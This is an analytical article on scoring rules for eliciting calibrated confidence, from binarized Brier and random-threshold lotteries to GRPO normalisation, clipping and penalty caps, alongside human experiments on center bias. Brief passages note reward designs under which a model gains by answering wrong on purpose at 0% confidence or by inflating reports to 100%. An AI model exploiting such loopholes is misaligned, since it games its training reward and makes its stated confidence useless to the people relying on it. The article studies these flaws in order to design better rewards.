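A participant who states confidence c wins with probability 1 − (c − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Stating 70% therefore gives a 91% chance of winning if the answer is right and a 51% chance if it is wrong. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% wins 79% of the time and stating 90% wins 75% of the time. The difference of 0.04 is the increase in expected Brier loss from stating 90% instead of 70%.

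### Why attitudes to risk drop out

Let V be the participant's satisfaction from winning and v the satisfaction from not winning. Then

Expected satisfaction = v + (V − v) × chance of winning

The report affects only the last factor, so anyone who prefers winning to losing does best by maximizing the chance of winning, which means stating p. In the quadratic payment scheme, however, the report changes the amounts of money, so attitudes to risk matter.

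Hossain and Okui (2010) prove this for any bounded loss function in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, an earlier version of the paper. They also extend it to some theories of choice in which people do not maximize expected satisfaction. Participants must still hold beliefs that behave like probabilities and have no separate stake in the outcome. In the experiments, the probabilities people reported were closer to the truth under the binarized rule than under quadratic payment.

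The log score is unbounded, so a developer has to clip c before binarizing the score. With a range of 1% to 99%, the largest penalty is 4.61, and dividing by that number turns penalties into chances. The division also reduces the weight at 50% from 4.0 to 0.87, compared with 2.0 for the binarized Brier score. Healy (2026) shows in the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods* that every other binarized rule has a lower minimum weight than Brier. Chances must lie between 0 and 1, which limits the total weight over the scale to 2, and Brier spreads that total evenly.

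### The random-threshold mechanism

A related lottery adapts a method that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed in 1964 for finding the lowest price at which someone would sell an item. The participant states c, and a computer then draws a threshold t between 0 and 1. When t is below c, the participant wins the prize if the answer is right. Otherwise, the participant wins it with probability t, whether or not the answer is right.

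Overstating confidence means sometimes betting on the answer when the lottery has better odds. With p = 0.7 and c = 80%, a draw of t = 0.75 leaves the participant with a 70% chance instead of a 75% one. Understating causes the opposite mistake. If the prize is worth 1, the expected prize is

p × c + ∫_c^1 t dt = pc + (1 − c²)/2

Its slope is p − c, so the maximum is at c = p. For a single graded answer, the expected prize is yc + (1 − c²)/2, which one can rewrite as

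½ + ½[y − (c − y)²]

The expression in square brackets is the RLCR reward, so this mechanism binarizes correctness and calibration together. An honest participant wins with probability (1 + p²)/2, which rises with p. The table compares the chances of winning under the two lotteries when a model can also choose its answer.

| Response | Binarized Brier | Random threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, p = 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.545 |
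| Honest, p = 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.745 |
| Honest, p = 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.905 |
| Deliberate error at 0% confidence | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Binarizing the Brier score does nothing to prevent deliberate errors, but the random-threshold mechanism makes them the worst option in the table.

The mechanism is also a random version of the threshold reward, scaled to give 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The computer draws t after the model has responded, and abstaining earns a reward of 1 with probability t instead of a fixed reward of t. Wu and colleagues average over t exactly, which gives the same expected reward without the random draws. Their unsuccessful experiment with random thresholds used a different task, in which the prompt included the value of t.

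Healy favors the random-threshold mechanism for people because they only have to prefer the better of two bets at each threshold, whereas the binarized Brier score requires them to combine their own uncertainty with the odds of a lottery. This advantage does not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the algorithm averages rewards over many samples and the model never has to reason about the lottery.

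### The cost in noise

No published study appears to have trained a language model with a binarized score, so the case for or against it is theoretical.

Averaged over the random draw, the binarized Brier reward equals the ordinary one plus 1. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the average training update is therefore the same. Individual rewards are much noisier. If an answer is right, a report of 80% wins with probability 0.96 and one of 70% with probability 0.91. A single prize has variance 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0384 in the first case and 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.0819 in the second. With n draws of each, the standard error of the difference is

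√((0.0384 + 0.0819) ÷ n)

The standard error equals the true difference of 0.05 after about 48 draws of each report. The ordinary Brier reward gives −0.04 and −0.09 every time, so one draw of each is enough to calculate the difference exactly.

In a group of eight correct answers, four with a reported confidence of 80% and four with 70%, there is a 58% chance that all eight win the binarized reward. When that happens, GRPO gets no training signal from the group, whereas the ordinary reward would always favor the answers reported at 80%.

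The comparison above holds the outcome fixed, but the model also has to learn from a mixture of right and wrong answers. If p is 0.7 and a developer scores each answer at both 70% and 80%, the honest report of 70% earns 0.01 more on average. Under the ordinary Brier reward, this difference equals one standard error after about 84 answers. With a separate prize draw for each report, that takes about 2,400 answers.

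Using one random number for the whole group reduces the noise. For two reports on the same answer, the one with the larger squared error can then never win when the other loses. In the example with a right answer, the number of draws falls from about 48 to 19. But a developer can remove this noise by using the chance of winning, 0.96 or 0.91, as the reward instead of drawing a prize, which gives the ordinary Brier reward plus 1. The lottery is useful in experiments because people's attitudes to money are unknown, but a training algorithm that maximizes average reward is already risk-neutral.

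Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, give some evidence that noisy rewards can be a practical problem. They trained a 7B model to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding forecasts on the result of each game failed, so they instead scored forecasts against the win rate in similar past situations and excluded the model's reasoning from the training updates. The model then matched the betting market's calibration. Because they changed two things, the result does not show how much the noise alone mattered. Turtel and colleagues, by contrast, trained useful forecasters on single outcomes. A binarized reward would add a second source of randomness to that of the outcome.

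### Reshaping a two-valued reward

Binarization does have one theoretical advantage. Suppose some step in training replaces each reward R with h(R), where h is an increasing function. If R is either 0 or 1, then

Expected reward = h(0) + [h(1) − h(0)] × chance of winning

The term in square brackets is a positive constant, so the best report is the same for every h. The argument about attitudes to risk is the same, with h in place of a person's satisfaction. Taking the square root of 1 − (c − y)² moves the best report from 70% to 65%, but taking the square root of a prize of 0 or 1 leaves the best report at 70%.

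The function must be the same for every response and must keep the two values distinct. The reward must also have only two values, so it can't include a separate bonus for correct answers. With a bonus of 1 and a binarized Brier prize of 1, the total can be 0, 1 or 2. If a later step takes the square root of that total, the best report for p = 0.7 falls to about 49%. The random-threshold mechanism avoids this because its single prize already includes correctness, so its best report stays at 70%.

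Binarizing the reward helps only if the training system reshapes rewards in a way the developer cannot predict or remove. If the developer can leave the ordinary reward unchanged, binarizing it adds noise without improving the incentive.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO divides by a standard deviation that depends on the rewards of the other responses in the group, so the same reward can lead to a different advantage in another group.

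This matters when all the responses in a group share one outcome, as in event forecasting. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that division then gives the two outcomes unequal weight. If σ₁ is the typical standard deviation of a group's rewards when y is 1, and σ₀ when y is 0, large groups in effect train toward

(p/σ₁) ÷ [p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀]

instead of p. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, prove a more general version for questions with any number of possible outcomes. The target equals p only if the standard deviations are equal.

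With the binarized Brier reward, the standard deviations for the two outcomes usually differ. Suppose p is 0.7 and the model's reports are all close to 70%. If the event happens, 91% of the responses earn the reward and the standard deviation is 0.29. If it does not, 51% earn it and the standard deviation is 0.50. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the signal from events that happened, which raises the target to 80%. As the model raises its reports, the target rises too, until both reach about 90%.

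Binarization can limit the distortion from dividing by the standard deviation when groups are small. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. This loses information from an ordinary score but not from a fixed prize, because the difference between a winner and a loser is always the same size. With two or three responses, every group that has both winners and losers has the same standard deviation, so division only rescales the update. With four or more, the standard deviation depends on the number of winners. For groups of eight, the same calculation gives a final report of about 75%. Removing the division prevents the distortion at any group size.

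### Other rewards with two values or random payments

An ordinary correctness reward also has only two values, but it is not a binarized score because the probability of receiving the higher reward does not depend on the stated confidence c.

The same reward can even push the model toward overconfidence when its probability of choosing an option serves as its confidence. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) explain in *SanSi* that the expected reward is then the probability on the right option, so the model does best by putting all its probability on the option most likely to be right. Apart from its scale, this expected reward is the linear score that Gao and colleagues compared with the Brier score.

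Random rewards alone are not enough either. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. Saying "derivable" without a proof earned a guaranteed reward, and saying "underivable" earned a larger one if a program accepted the model's evidence. In a control, "underivable" earned its reward at random, with a probability fixed at the model's initial success rate, so both versions had the same expected reward at the start. In one set of runs, all four models trained with the checking program ended up correctly identifying 68% to 85% of underivable cases, while all four control models ended up identifying almost none. The control gave no extra reward for better evidence. By contrast, the chance of winning under a binarized score depends on the model's report and the outcome each time, so its expected value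 continues to match the ordinary score as the model improves.

### Correct minus stated probability

Another reward uses sampled answers to reproduce the Brier score's training signal without a lottery. It applies to models that choose from a list of options and use their own choice probabilities as confidence. The algorithm samples an option i and gives a reward of yᵢ − qᵢ, where qᵢ is the model's probability for that option and yᵢ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if not. An option with a probability of 70% gets 0.3 if it is right and −0.7 if it is wrong.

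A policy-gradient algorithm multiplies this reward by the gradient of ln qᵢ, the direction of change that makes the sampled option more likely. Since qᵢ∇ln qᵢ = ∇qᵢ, the average update is

Σ qᵢ(yᵢ − qᵢ)∇ln qᵢ = Σ (yᵢ − qᵢ)∇qᵢ

= −½∇Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

This is half the update from the Brier reward, summed over the options. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the same derivation. Subtracting the average reward of a group of G samples only multiplies the update by (G − 1)/G.

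The result depends on treating each reward as a fixed number, even though it contains the model's own probability. If two options have 0.7 and 0.3 chances of being right, the average reward is highest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Training leads to 0.7 and 0.3 instead, because the update doesn't account for how changing the probabilities changes the reward. A developer who selected models by their average reward would therefore favor the wrong probabilities.

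Gan and colleagues tested this method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions without writing text. They first trained it for 200 steps with a supervised loss, the sum of a log and a Brier penalty. For the remaining 800 steps, they either continued with that loss or switched to the sampled reward, using 32 sampled answers per question. Across three runs of each version, the sampled reward gave 71.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.076, while the supervised loss gave 72.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.093. When questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them, the model gave a confident answer to 21.6% with the sampled reward and 17.5% with the supervised loss. These differences may come from removing the log penalty as well as from sampling.

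This reward does not work for verbalized confidence. If a model writes c as a separate number and receives y − c, its expected reward is p − c, so the best report is always 0%. The match with Brier holds only if qᵢ is the actual probability with which the model chooses the option, which a written number is not.

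## How people misreport under these rules

Experimental economists can test a payment rule by asking people about probabilities they already know. If participants can see that an urn holds 80 red balls and 20 blue ones, an honest report of the chance of drawing red is 80%, and researchers can measure how far each report departs from that. In several experiments, the reports tended to shift toward 50%, a pattern called center bias.

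The cause of this bias matters for reward design. If people misreport because their satisfaction doesn't rise in proportion to money, a nonlinear transformation of a model's reward could reproduce the bias. There is less reason to expect it in a model if people misreport because they misread a table of payoffs, since a model doesn't have to read one during training.

### Risk aversion under quadratic payment

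Quadratic payment is the Brier reward paid in money. Let r be the person's report, the counterpart of a model's c. The person receives a − b(1 − r)² if the event happens and a − br² if it does not, where a and b are fixed sums. If U(x) is the person's satisfaction from an amount x, then

Expected satisfaction = p U(a − b(1 − r)²) + (1 − p) U(a − br²)

At the best report, the slope of this expression with respect to r is zero, so

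p × U′(payoff if it happens) × 2b(1 − r) = (1 − p) × U′(payoff if not) × 2br

Rearranging gives

r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] × U′(payoff if it happens)/U′(payoff if not)

U′ is the value of one more cent. For a risk-neutral person it never changes, so the last ratio is 1 and the best report r equals p. For a risk-averse person U is concave, so U′ falls as the payoff grows. If p is above one half, r is too, and the payoff is larger when the event happens. This makes the last ratio less than 1, so r is below p. If p is below one half, the ratio is greater than 1 and r is above p. A person who enjoys risk has a convex U, which pushes their reports toward 0% or 100%.

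With a smooth U, a person reports exactly 50% only when p is 0.5. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, can lead to a 50% report over a wide range of p. Suppose the payment is $1 minus the squared error. Reporting 50% guarantees 75 cents, and a loss-averse person may count each cent below that sum twice as heavily as each cent above it. The ratio in the formula is then one half for any report above 50%. With p = 0.6, the right-hand side is 1.5 × ½ = 0.75, which implies a report below 50%. That contradicts a report above 50%, so the person stays at 50%.

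| True probability | Best report, satisfaction = √payment | Best report, losses count double |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 58% | 50% |
| 70% | 65% | 54% |
| 80% | 74% | 67% |
| 90% | 83% | 82% |
| 99% | 96% | 98% |

The bias from a smooth U depends on what else the person counts as part of the payoff. If the participant in the middle column also received a fixed $9 and considered the total, the best report at p = 0.7 would be almost 70%. Risk aversion can therefore explain a large bias when the sums are small only if people judge the payment mostly on its own.

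One remedy is to keep the payment rule and correct the reports afterwards. *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) developed such a method and showed in an experiment that it is feasible. As Hossain and Okui describe it, participants first report many known probabilities under quadratic payment. Researchers use those reports to work out how each person distorts, then reverse the distortion in reports about the event of interest. Hossain and Okui object that the first step takes time and that a person's attitudes may change between the two steps. The correction also cannot recover p when a person gives the same report for different probabilities. In the flat stretch in the last column of the table, for example, a report of 50% could come from any p between one third and two thirds.

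### Quadratic against binarized payment

Binarized payment, in which the score sets the chance of a fixed prize, should remove the effect of a curved U. Hossain and Okui tested this with 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw the exact mix of 100 colored balls in an urn and reported the chance of drawing a certain color. After ten practice rounds under both rules, the students played one paid round under each, in random order. Under the quadratic rule they received 600 yen minus 800 times the squared error. Under the binarized rule they either gained 600 yen or lost 200, with the chances set so that an honest report had the same expected payment as under the quadratic rule.

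The typical (root-mean-square) error was 13.0 percentage points under quadratic payment and 10.3 under binarized payment, a difference of about 2.7 points. Hossain and Okui describe the improvement as 8 points, which is the square root of the difference between the average squared errors.

They also fitted a straight line relating reports to true probabilities. Honest reporting would give a slope of 1. The slope was 0.84 under quadratic payment and 0.92 under binarized payment, and a statistical test rejected fully honest reporting under both rules. For a true probability of 20%, the lines give average reports of 25% under quadratic payment and 21% under binarized payment. For 80%, both give about 76%, so the binarized rule's advantage was mainly at the lower end of the scale.

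The link with risk aversion supports the theory. Before the main task, the students priced five lotteries. Each additional lottery that a student priced at or below its average payout was associated with a slope 0.056 lower under quadratic payment. Under binarized payment, the corresponding change was 0.016, too small to distinguish from zero. In a second experiment, in Hong Kong, 62 students estimated a company's earnings from ten forecasts. In that task, even a risk-averse person does best to report the average under quadratic payment, and the students were almost equally accurate under both rules.

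This comparison had two weaknesses. Every student read about both rules, which may have revealed what the researchers were looking for, and Hossain and Okui discarded some of the larger errors before the analysis. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the probability experiment with 120 participants in Melbourne. They compared people who had seen only one rule and discarded nothing. The urns held 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 red balls out of 100. The table leaves out the 50-ball urn and gives average distances in percentage points.

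| Attitude to risk | Payment | Participants | Distance from the truth | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | Quadratic | 34 | 15 | 19 |
| Averse | Binarized | 38 | 9 | 25 |
| Neutral | Quadratic | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Neutral | Binarized | 15 | 12 | 23 |
| Seeking | Quadratic | 10 | 11 | 29 |
| Seeking | Binarized | 7 | 11 | 21 |

Reports differed reliably between the rules only among risk-averse participants. Under quadratic payment, their reports were less accurate and closer to 50%, as the formula predicts. When Erkal and colleagues pooled all participants, binarized reports were still more accurate, but the difference was only just significant.

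The last column also shows that binarized payment, which removes the incentive to hedge against risk, reduced center bias but did not eliminate it. The true probabilities are 32.5 points from 50% on average, but reports under the binarized rule were only 21 to 25 points away in every group, including people who are neutral toward risk or seek it.

### When people can see the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that people reported less honestly under the binarized rule when they knew what each report would earn. If a payment rule works as intended, this knowledge should make reports more honest.

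Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance that the computer would select the red one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. They then used a slider to report the probability of red, competing for an $8 prize under the binarized rule. Each student did this in ten rounds. All of them read that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning, but five groups of about 60 people received different further information:

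- **Information:** a description of the lottery, the chances of winning shown on screen for every possible report, and the chance actually earned after each round.
- **Calculator:** the same, plus a tool that combined the two chances (one for each urn) into a single overall chance of winning.
- **No information:** none of these details.
- **Feedback:** no details at first, but the chance earned after each round.
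- **Description:** a short verbal account of how the lottery worked, with no chances of winning.

The table gives the share of reports that differed from the known probability. The last two columns split the errors for probabilities other than 50%, leaving out the few reports on the opposite side of 50% from the known probability.

| Group | False at 50% | False at other probabilities | Toward 50% | Toward the nearer end |
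|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Calculator | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| No information | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback, rounds 1–2 | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback, rounds 9–10 | 25.5% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |
| Description | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |

Across all probabilities, 41.5% of reports were false in the Information group and 21.7% in the No information group. With full information, 15% of participants reported honestly in all ten rounds, compared with 50% without it. False reports in the Information group were off by 17 points on average. When Danz and colleagues ignored errors of up to five points, 40.6% of that group's reports at probabilities other than 50% were still false.

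When the known probability was 50%, roughly a fifth to a quarter of reports in every group were false. Some errors must therefore come from confusion or carelessness, regardless of what people know about the payment. The incentives made a difference only when the honest report was away from 50%.

The strongest evidence that the bias is toward 50% comes from comparing the groups. Errors toward 50% were almost five times as common in the Information group as in the No information group, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Within the Information group, errors toward 50% outnumbered errors toward the nearer end of the scale, but that difference was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.058).

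The Feedback group fits this account less well. Its false reports became more common as people learned what their reports had earned, which supports the claim that knowing the incentives increases misreporting. But in the last two rounds, more than three times as many errors went toward the nearer end as toward 50%, although Danz and colleagues present the group as evidence of growing center bias. The feedback showed the chance of winning under only one outcome, so a person who reported 70% and saw red come up would learn that their chance was 91%, and might conclude that a higher report would have been better.

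Center bias also appeared when participants had to work out the probability themselves, revising their reports after seeing one and then two balls from the selected urn. Hardly anyone does that calculation exactly, so the researchers counted reports more than 15 points from the correct answer. These made up 33% of the Information group's reports and 25% to 28% in most other conditions. When the correct answer was between 15% and 35% or between 65% and 85%, people with full information reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for people without it.

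### Hedging, confusion and weak incentives

One likely cause is hedging, which means giving up some chance of winning in the likelier case to gain more in the other. If red has an 80% chance, the binarized rule offers these choices:

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
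| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue. This trade looks attractive to anyone who doesn't weight the two cases by their probabilities, and it looks even better when beliefs are more extreme. A person who is 99% sure of red but reports 89% raises the chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the urn is blue, and lowers it by only about one point if it is red.

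Some participants described this reasoning in a questionnaire. One believed that "leaving each chance at 75 percent was my best chance" of making money, although an honest report of 80% wins 84% of the time. In effect, such people treat a chance of winning like an amount of money and prefer the guaranteed 75% chance. A concave or loss-averse U applied to those chances would produce the same center bias as quadratic payment, even though the prize is fixed.

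The incentives near the truth are also weak. Being 10 points off lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents on an $8 prize, and being 5 points off costs 2 cents. Only one guess in each of two rounds counted for payment, so most guesses earned nothing. Weak incentives make hedging cheap, but they don't explain the direction of the errors, because when the truth is 80%, reporting 90% costs the same 8 cents as reporting 70%.

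The calculator helped with a different problem, the difficulty of combining two chances into one. In that group, errors toward 50% were no more common than errors toward the nearer end. Danz and colleagues use the error rates away from 50% for a rough division of the Information group's mistakes:

- 38% come from the task itself, since they remain when people know nothing about the incentives.
- 25% come from trouble combining the two chances, since the calculator removes them.
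- 37% come from something else about the incentives, such as a wish to hedge.

The middle share is the least certain because the calculator's effect on these errors was only marginally significant. Participants who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning benefited more from the calculator, so some of the errors left in the last share may come from people who did not use it well.

Ordinary risk aversion does not explain these results well. It should not affect reports under the binarized rule, and participants' choices between lotteries and sure payments did not predict who misreported. Danz and colleagues then ran the same comparison with quadratic payment, using 60 people in each group. False reports away from 50% rose from 25.6% without details of the incentives to 39.2% with them, and risk attitudes again did not predict them. This conflicts with the two earlier comparisons, in which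 risk-averse people distorted more under quadratic payment. Risk aversion may contribute to center bias in those comparisons, but people can show the bias without it.

Rounding cannot explain the false reports of known probabilities either, because all five probabilities were already multiples of ten. It could have affected the revised reports, only 6.9% of which matched a correct answer strictly between 0% and 100%, but we cannot distinguish rounding from calculation errors in those reports.

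In a separate test, Danz and colleagues had 162 participants choose between pairs of lottery tickets instead of reporting a probability. The eleven pairs had the same chances of winning as reports of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Participants knew that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20% in one choice and 30% in another, and they picked the pair they preferred. When the probability was 20%, 50.6% chose a pair closer to the center than the best one, and 19.8% chose a pair closer to the 0% end. At 30%, the shares were 38.3% and 18.5%. In both choices, most people failed to pick the pair that gave them the best chance of winning. Unlike in the main experiment, nobody had told them that one choice was best, so this test measures how people respond to the incentives alone.

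### Effects on later conclusions

Center bias makes individual reports less accurate and shrinks the measured differences between groups. If 40% of people always reported 50% and the rest reported honestly, a true 15-point gap between two groups would appear as 9 points.

Danz and colleagues demonstrated the problem by repeating Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund's 2007 study of gender and competition. Participants added two-digit numbers for two minutes, and later chose between a fixed rate for each correct sum and a four-person tournament in which only the winner earned money. At the end, they stated the probability that they had come in each place, from first to fourth, in their group. Everyone faced the binarized rule, but only half saw the chances of winning. The table compares men and women with the same performance, and each figure shows how many percentage points women were below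 men.

| Gap between men and women | Incentives hidden | Incentives shown |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of coming first | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Choosing the tournament | 25.8 | 35.7 |
| Choosing the tournament, adjusted for stated probability | 14.6 | 38.2 |

With the incentives hidden, men were clearly more confident than women, and this accounted for part of the gender gap in choosing the tournament, as in the original study. With the incentives shown, the confidence gap almost vanished, and adjusting for confidence explained none of the gap in tournament choice. A researcher with only the second set of data would conclude that confidence played no role.

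However, the experiment had too few people (74 in one group and 68 in the other) to establish the size of this effect. The two confidence gaps differ by 11 points, only about 1.4 standard errors. The pattern of results is more convincing evidence because it matches what center bias would produce, with men's beliefs further from the center and moving more when the incentives were visible.

### Simpler and unpaid questions

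Hiding the incentives produced the most accurate reports in the Pittsburgh experiments. Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable recommending this, because a payment rule is supposed to work through its incentives. They suggest asking less precise questions with stronger incentives. A researcher could ask which outcome is most likely and pay for a correct answer, or ask only whether a probability exceeds the cutoff that matters for the study. The second option resembles a threshold reward.

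In their original study, Niederle and Vesterlund paid participants $1 for correctly guessing their rank. Maria Recalde and Vesterlund later used the same question with 263 participants. Adjusting for confidence reduced the gender gap in choosing the tournament from 27.8 to 18.9 points, so even this coarse measure detected a difference that the detailed one missed when its incentives were visible.

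Online experiments suggest that paying people for accuracy may do little to improve it. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2022) compared a flat fee with the binarized rule and with a random-threshold lottery like the one described earlier. For known probabilities, average accuracy was the same under all three. The flat fee took the least time, and the random-threshold lottery was the hardest to understand. Burdea and Woon conclude that the quality of online reports may depend less on whether a rule formally rewards honesty than on how easily people understand the task and how much effort the payment encourages.

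*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compared the same two lotteries with questions that carried no reward for accuracy. The lotteries required significantly more mental effort. A summary on the research center's blog, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, concludes that the lotteries' theoretical advantages do not always lead to better data.

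Danz and colleagues also cite several earlier studies that favor incentives. In these studies, payment rules that reward honesty produced better reports than rules that do not, and both produced better reports than no payment. Payment could help more when questions take effort, and known probabilities are a poor test of this because participants can read the answer on the screen. However, the revised reports in the Pittsburgh experiment showed no such gain from seeing the incentives.

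Healy and Kagel gave the most direct reply to Danz and colleagues. They studied teams and read the chat messages in which members discussed their answers. On easy questions, misreporting was very low under both the binarized rule and a list of choices between bets, which is one way to present the random-threshold lottery. Hiding the incentives also worked well but was not necessary. The chats contained very little evidence of deliberate manipulation, though slightly more under the binarized rule than under the list. Healy and Kagel attribute misreporting on hard questions to confusion and mistakes. When they repeated Danz and colleagues' experiment, the results depended on the screen design.

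Teams may catch errors that a person working alone would make, so these results do not show that the Pittsburgh findings were wrong. They do suggest that binarized payment does not automatically cause center bias, and that showing the two chances side by side may encourage people to hedge. Healy and Kagel also tried a rule that does not reward honesty, and most people still told the truth. Since many people answer honestly whatever the payment, an accurate report under a proper rule is weak evidence that the rule caused it.

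## What clipping and reshaping do to the best report

Risk-averse people misreport under quadratic payment because their satisfaction is a curved function of the money. A developer can accidentally introduce the same curve into a reward. Training code may cap large penalties, compress rewards into a fixed range, or limit the stated confidence so that the log score stays finite. Some of these changes alter which report has the highest expected reward.

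The best-report curve plots that report against p. To find it, one takes a value of p, computes p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c) for every confidence the model can state, and keeps the c with the highest result. Here f(c) and g(c) are again the rewards for right and wrong answers. If both are smooth, the best report lies where the slope is zero:

p f′(c) + (1 − p) g′(c) = 0

For the Brier reward the solution is c = p, so the curve is the diagonal. The equation also shows that a change to a reward leaves the best report where it was if it multiplies both slopes by the same positive factor at each c, but moves it if it scales one slope more than the other.

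### Changes that leave the curve alone

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the slopes unchanged, and multiplying every reward by a positive number scales both slopes equally. A developer can also add different constants for right and wrong answers, as long as neither depends on c. These constants change how much the model gains from answering correctly, but not which confidence it should state.

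Bani-Harouni and colleagues rescaled their log rewards to between −1 and 1, which amounts to multiplying them by about 0.29 and adding about 1. They also gave correct answers an extra 0.25. Neither step changes the best report. The reward for OpenForecaster, a forecasting system that Ye and colleagues retrained for comparison, looks more complicated but simplifies to 2 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. This is the Brier reward with a correctness bonus of 2, twice the minimum needed to rule out deliberate errors.

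Penalties for unreadable replies are also harmless if they are large enough. Ye and colleagues prove that a format penalty does not change the optimal forecast if a well-formatted reply can express it. But if an unreadable reply earned 0 under the Brier reward, it would score higher than every honest report that was less than certain. Turtel and colleagues therefore gave unreadable replies −1 under Brier and −8 under log, at or below the score of the worst valid forecast. They used 0 under the spherical score, because valid forecasts never earn less.

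Multiplying stops being harmless when the factor depends on the outcome. Suppose a developer doubles the calibration penalty for wrong answers only. For any strictly proper rule, the best report then satisfies

c/(1 − c) = ½ × p/(1 − p)

Under the weighted reward, a model with p = 0.7 should state 54%, and one with p = 0.3 should state 18%. When p is about two thirds or higher, a person who counts losses double would report the same confidence as the model. When p is low, that person's reports move up towards 50%, whereas the weighted reward lowers the model's reports at every p.

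Scale also matters when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This is usually β times the relative entropy between the new and old output distributions, known as a KL penalty. Turtel and colleagues left it out because it trades forecast quality against closeness to the old model. If only the stated confidence can vary, the optimal policy writes c with a probability proportional to

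(starting probability of c) × exp(expected reward for c ÷ β)

If p = 0.7 and the starting model writes "90%" four times out of five and "70%" otherwise, the optimal policy under the Brier reward with β = 0.05 still writes "90%" 64% of the time. Under the log reward, which penalizes this error more, the share falls to 16%. With β = 0.005, the value used in the retraining of OpenForecaster, the share under Brier is about 0.1%. Halving the reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a developer who scales down a reward for convenience may keep the model closer to its starting behavior.

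### Clipping the stated confidence

The usual way to keep the log score finite is to replace c with the nearest value between ε and 1 − ε before computing either reward. Both rewards are then flat outside that range. For p between ε and 1 − ε, the best report is still p. For p above 1 − ε, all reports from 1 − ε to 100%, including p, tie for the highest expected reward. The clipped reward is therefore still proper, but no longer strictly proper.

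The log-like reward of Wu and colleagues has the same clip, because it leaves out thresholds in the two end zones. It also has another flat zone at the lower limit, where right and wrong answers both earn 0, so raising p from 0 to ε does not increase the model's reward. With ε = 0.01, this affects only questions that the model almost never gets right.

Within a flat zone, the reward doesn't affect which number the model reports, so the model may keep whatever habit it had before. With ε = 0.001, a model that is 99.95% sure gets the same reward for writing "100%" as for writing "99.95%". Few users would notice the difference, but someone who relies on failures being very rare would.

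The clip has a larger effect on a coarse scale. On the 0 to 10 scale of the trivia experiments, "10" beats "9" only if p exceeds 0.978, compared with 0.95 under Brier. "10" earns ln(0.999 ÷ 0.9) = 0.104 more than "9" if the answer is right and ln(0.1 ÷ 0.001) = 4.605 less if it is wrong, and the two balance at p = 4.605 ÷ (4.605 + 0.104). The best report under the log reward is therefore not always the available value nearest p. At p = 0.96, for example, it is "9", even though p is closer to 0.999 than to 0.9. Under the Brier loss of Li and colleagues, the best report is always the nearest available value. For the wider family of proper rewards, Tan and colleagues prove only that it is the available value just above or just below p.

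Elsewhere on the scale the log reward hardly departs from ordinary rounding. It switches from "8" to "9" at 0.855 and from "5" to "6" at 0.550. Only the two end steps depend on ε:

| Clipping limit ε | "10" counts as | "10" beats "9" when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.928 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.950 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.960 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.978 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.985 |

Bani-Harouni and colleagues argue that clipping has a minor effect if ε is small enough. That is true of the flat zones, but on their 0 to 10 scale, a smaller ε means the model must be more certain before "10" is its best report. A model trained this way should use "10" rarely, which a reader could mistake for underconfidence. A developer could set ε to 0.02 to make "10" mean "above 95%", or let the model state whole percentages instead.

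### Cutting off the penalty

Limiting the reward itself looks similar in code but is a different operation. Suppose a developer caps the Brier penalty at 0.5. A wrong answer reaches that cap at a stated confidence of 71%. Above 71%, raising the confidence no longer increases the penalty for a wrong answer but still reduces the penalty for a right one, so any model that reports more than 71% should report 100%.

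Stating 100% then earns −0.5 × (1 − p) on average, and an honest report in the unaffected range earns −p(1 − p). Stating 100% therefore earns more whenever p exceeds 0.5. By symmetry, the best report is 0% whenever p is below 0.5. With the limit, a reward that was strictly proper favors an honest report only at 0%, 50% and 100%.

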